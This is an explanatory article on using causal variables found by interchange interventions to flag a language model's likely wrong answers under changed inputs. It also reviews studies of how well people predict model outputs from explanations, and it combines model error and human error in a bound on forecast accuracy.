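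Suppose the familiar price questions are in dollars and a new one is in pounds. The network answers yes, £5.00 is between £3.00 and £8.00. If it did this by checking both bounds, both checks came out true. Copying its lower-bound check into a dollar question whose price is too low should then change the dollar answer from no to yes. The program tests the upper-bound check in the same way. If many copies fail to change the answer, the network probably reached its yes in some other way, so the program gives that yes a low score. The program can compute this score without the right answer to the new question.

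The second method, value probing, uses the same aligned part but makes no swaps when it scores a new question. The researchers train a linear classifier on the familiar questions to predict the variable's value, such as whether the first or the second name is the repeated one. For a new question, the score is the classifier's probability for its top choice. A score of 98% means the activations clearly resemble those for one value, while 55% means they lie close to the boundary between two. Value probing takes less computation than counterfactual simulation, which needs an extra run of the network for every familiar question it uses.

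### Five tasks and ten changes

The team tried both methods on five tasks. Llama had to judge prices, find the non-repeated name in a sentence, name the country a city is in, and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. In the fifth, the team told Llama to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, then showed it a passage and asked which book it came from. An answer that gave away the book or its author counted as wrong.

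For each task, the team made two changes that lowered Llama's accuracy but were meant to leave the task the same. For example, they added typing errors to the price questions, and they replaced common American names with those of ancient Chinese poets. One change to the multiple-choice questions added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A", and the team removed the questions where A was correct.

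One baseline was Llama's confidence, based on the probability it gave to the words of its answer. Another was a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the prompt's last word. Unlike the two new methods, this probe needs examples of wrong answers.

The measure was AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

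On familiar inputs, the probe beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks, including prices, where it scored 0.96 to 0.91. The ranking changed when the inputs changed. The table shows one change of inputs for each of four tasks, with the best result where a method had several versions.

| Change | Llama's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe at last word | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
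|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Names of Chinese poets | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Misleading fifth option | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97%, 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation came first on eight of the ten changes. On MMLU it had little or no advantage, trailing confidence slightly on the familiar questions and leading it by only 0.04 with the misleading option. The team thinks this is probably because the high-level model covers only how Llama picks the position of an option, not the law or algebra needed to choose it.

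The city task shows the effect of a larger change. The prompt gave two example cities from one country, then asked about a city somewhere else. When both examples were in Vietnam, Llama was right 89% of the time, and both counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score reached 0.93. With examples from Suriname, Llama's accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

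The scoring rule also mattered. In the currency test, the version that scored 0.86 looks for a yes or no in Llama's free-form reply. A version that uses the probabilities of the reply's first words scored 0.62, slightly below plain confidence.

These results support using causal variables to flag doubtful answers, but the team chose changes that kept the structure of the task. The results therefore don't cover changes such as lengthening a list, where the mechanism itself can shift. Predicting behaviour also may not require testing a variable's causal role. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that classified strings of brackets, and could predict their behaviour on unfamiliar strings by observing the networks without intervening.

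### From a ranking to a forecast

An AUC-ROC of 0.86 doesn't mean 86% of forecasts will be right. Half the answers in each test set were wrong, but Llama gets only 9% of the questions in the new currency wrong.

Suppose a cut-off flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Among 100 questions in the new currency, it would flag about seven of the nine wrong answers and 18 of the 91 right ones, so most flagged answers would be right. Someone who forecast an error for every flagged answer and no error for the rest would be correct 80% of the time, compared with 91% for someone who forecast that every answer would be right.

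The flags are more useful for deciding when not to forecast. Skipping the flagged answers would leave about 75, and Llama would be right on about 98% of them.

A flag also doesn't identify the answer the network will give instead. A yes/no question has only one other answer, but a question whose answer is a country has more than a hundred. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and Zhang, 2026) found that circuits, which are small parts of a network meant to account for its behaviour on a task, can match the network's correct answers almost perfectly and still predict its mistakes poorly. On a name task, circuits from GPT-2 small gave the same answer as the full network on at least 97.3% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong.

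### Does a higher IIA make a better predictor?

Huang and colleagues compared IIA with AUC-ROC for alignments that varied in size and location. On familiar inputs, alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better. But this relation disappeared as IIA approached 1, and some alignments in early layers were weak predictors despite a very high IIA.

The team's explanation is that the network easily computes these early variables whether or not its final answer is right. The month questions fit this explanation, because Llama made many of its errors on them after the addition step.

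*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies both methods to a language model that judges whether programs work, and draws a similar distinction. IIA measures whether the aligned part controls the model's verdict, but the verdict can be wrong even when the researcher knows exactly which activations control it.

A high IIA is therefore a reasonable first filter for a variable meant to predict correctness. If two alignments both score near 100%, Huang and colleagues would prefer the one with the higher AUC-ROC. Measuring AUC-ROC requires answers already marked right or wrong.

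### What the program has and a person lacks

Both methods need the network's activations on the new input, but a person working through the high-level model has only the input. Given a price in pounds, that person compares it with the two bounds and gets the correct answer, just as with a price in dollars. The person can't tell from this calculation whether Llama has made the same comparisons.

The person's success rate is then Llama's accuracy, which falls from 96% to 91% with the new currency and to 80% with typing errors. The high AUC-ROC of counterfactual simulation doesn't improve these forecasts unless someone runs the program and gives the person its scores. By then the network has already answered, so the scores are more useful for deciding whether to trust its answer than for predicting it.

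### Whether explanations help people predict

No published study appears to have measured how well people predict a network's outputs by running a high-level model that researchers had tested with interchange interventions. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of explanation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how a neural network would classify film reviews or people's incomes, first without explanations and then with them. The study balanced cases the network got right with cases it got wrong, so that nobody could do well by working out the correct answer. That precaution would matter as much in a study of sums or prices.

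Across more than 2,100 responses, only two of 20 comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold, which about one in 20 would pass by luck. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a starting average of 71%. Explanations that showed a similar example raised accuracy by 10 points, from 63%, when students had to predict the network's output on an edited input. (The study calls this task "counterfactual simulation" too, but it changes only the input, not the network's internals.) Both estimates have margins of about nine points.

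Fluent explanations from a newer language model, GPT-4, improved people's predictions even less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. Accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also settled the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

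Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, come closest to asking how good an explanation must be. They showed 200 people wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. A peak or valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size, determined each curve's class. A coloured band marked where to look. The researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions, with the band shifted to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the decisive region. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then classified 20 more without feedback.

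| Overlap with the decisive region | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. People clearly scored lower with a 70% band than with a 100% band, but the difference between 100% and 85% could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of two. The averages also hide a split among people given the 100% band, some of whom did very well while others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than three quarters of the curves right.

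These percentages measure how well a band lines up with part of a curve, so they are not values of IIA. The participants also had to discover the rule themselves, whereas a high-level model states it. The result that carries over is that people given a fully correct explanation were still wrong on 31% of the curves, although some curves may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule. Only 14 of the 51 people with a perfect band could name the right pattern afterwards.

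### Mistakes in running a model by hand

People make mistakes even when they have the whole model in front of them. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave online participants three small models to run on given inputs: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a tiny neural network. The tree was a diagram, and the other two were forms that led people through the arithmetic. Participants then predicted what would happen if one input changed, without working through the form again. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best.

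| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after one input changed | Share who ran it correctly, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 27% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 20% |

The last column is our calculation for the first input. Every question had two possible answers, so people who guess are right half the time. If 54% of people ran the tree correctly and the other 46% guessed, 77% would be right overall.

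These measure the person's own error directly, though for models that are harder to run than two comparisons of a price. People took longer as the number of operations grew, but their accuracy clearly fell only for the decision trees, perhaps because the other two models covered narrower ranges of operation counts.

Limited memory is one reason people make mistakes in longer calculations. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) had people work through 11-line programs without notes. Each line set a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones, then disappeared. The 14 people in the analysis reached line 7.9 on average before making a mistake or finishing. Of their 101 errors, 53 were consistent with mixing up two variables they had already seen. These errors typically came around line 7, while plain arithmetic errors came around line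 3 or 4.

The high-level models for prices and equality have only two or three variables, well within this limit, unlike the 20-score formula for finding names in a list.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as the forecasters, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes. Forecasts from language models don't measure human error. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's yes/no forecasts matched people's only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations.

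### Adding the two errors together

A forecast made by simulation can fail because the high-level model is wrong about the network or because the person runs it incorrectly. Let $a$ be the chance that the high-level model's output matches the network's, and $h$ the chance that the person gets a different output from the one the high-level model gives. The forecast is right whenever neither error occurs. The chance that at least one occurs is no more than the sum of the two, so

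$$P(\text{forecast right}) \;\geq\; 1 - \big[(1-a) + h\big] = a - h.$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $h = 0.10$, the forecast is right at least 85% of the time, whether or not the errors are related.

The rate can be higher, because two errors sometimes cancel. If the high-level model predicts yes, the network outputs no and the person mistakenly works out no, the forecast is right by accident. With independent errors and yes/no answers, the forecast is right 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time. If the person slips on every case the high-level model gets wrong, the rate reaches 95%. Some overlap is plausible, since a price a few cents from a bound may lead both Llama and a tired reader to err, but it isn't safe to assume.

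For an edit to the network, $a$ is the success rate of swaps of the same kind, and for an ordinary output it is the high-level model's ordinary accuracy on that kind of input. With $h = 0.10$, forecasts of Llama's price answers are right at least 86% of the time on familiar questions, 81% on questions in the new currency and 70% on questions with typing errors. These are the figures to use when weighing the gain from a correct forecast against the loss from a wrong one.

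### When a more detailed model gives worse forecasts

Adding variables to a high-level model can raise $a$ by capturing cases that a simpler model misses, but it also gives the person more steps to carry out and more values to keep apart. If each step goes wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, a three-step calculation contains an error about 6% of the time and a ten-step one about 18%.

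Suppose a simple model has three steps and matches the network 90% of the time, while a detailed one has ten steps and matches it 95% of the time. The table shows the lowest possible success rate for each, assuming any error produces a wrong output.

| Error rate per step | Simple model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84% | 77% |
| 0.5% | 89% | 90% |

At the higher error rate, the simple model gives the better guarantee even though it describes the network less accurately. At the lower error rate, which someone might reach by writing down each value, the detailed model gives a slightly better guarantee. Extra variables improve the guarantee only if they raise $a$ by more than they raise $h$.

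A researcher can measure $a$ and $h$ separately. To estimate $a$, a computer can run the high-level model and the network on the same inputs. To estimate $h$, people work through the high-level model on a set of inputs, and the researcher compares their outputs with the computer's. Estimating $h$ doesn't require the network. Asking people how sure they feel is a poor substitute for measuring $h$. Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped, and in the study by Baer and colleagues, ratings tracked accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

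Having people forecast the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs is more informative still. This gives one success rate that includes both kinds of error and any overlap between them. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the test should include enough of the network's mistakes to show whether people can predict them, with separate results for the network's correct and incorrect answers.
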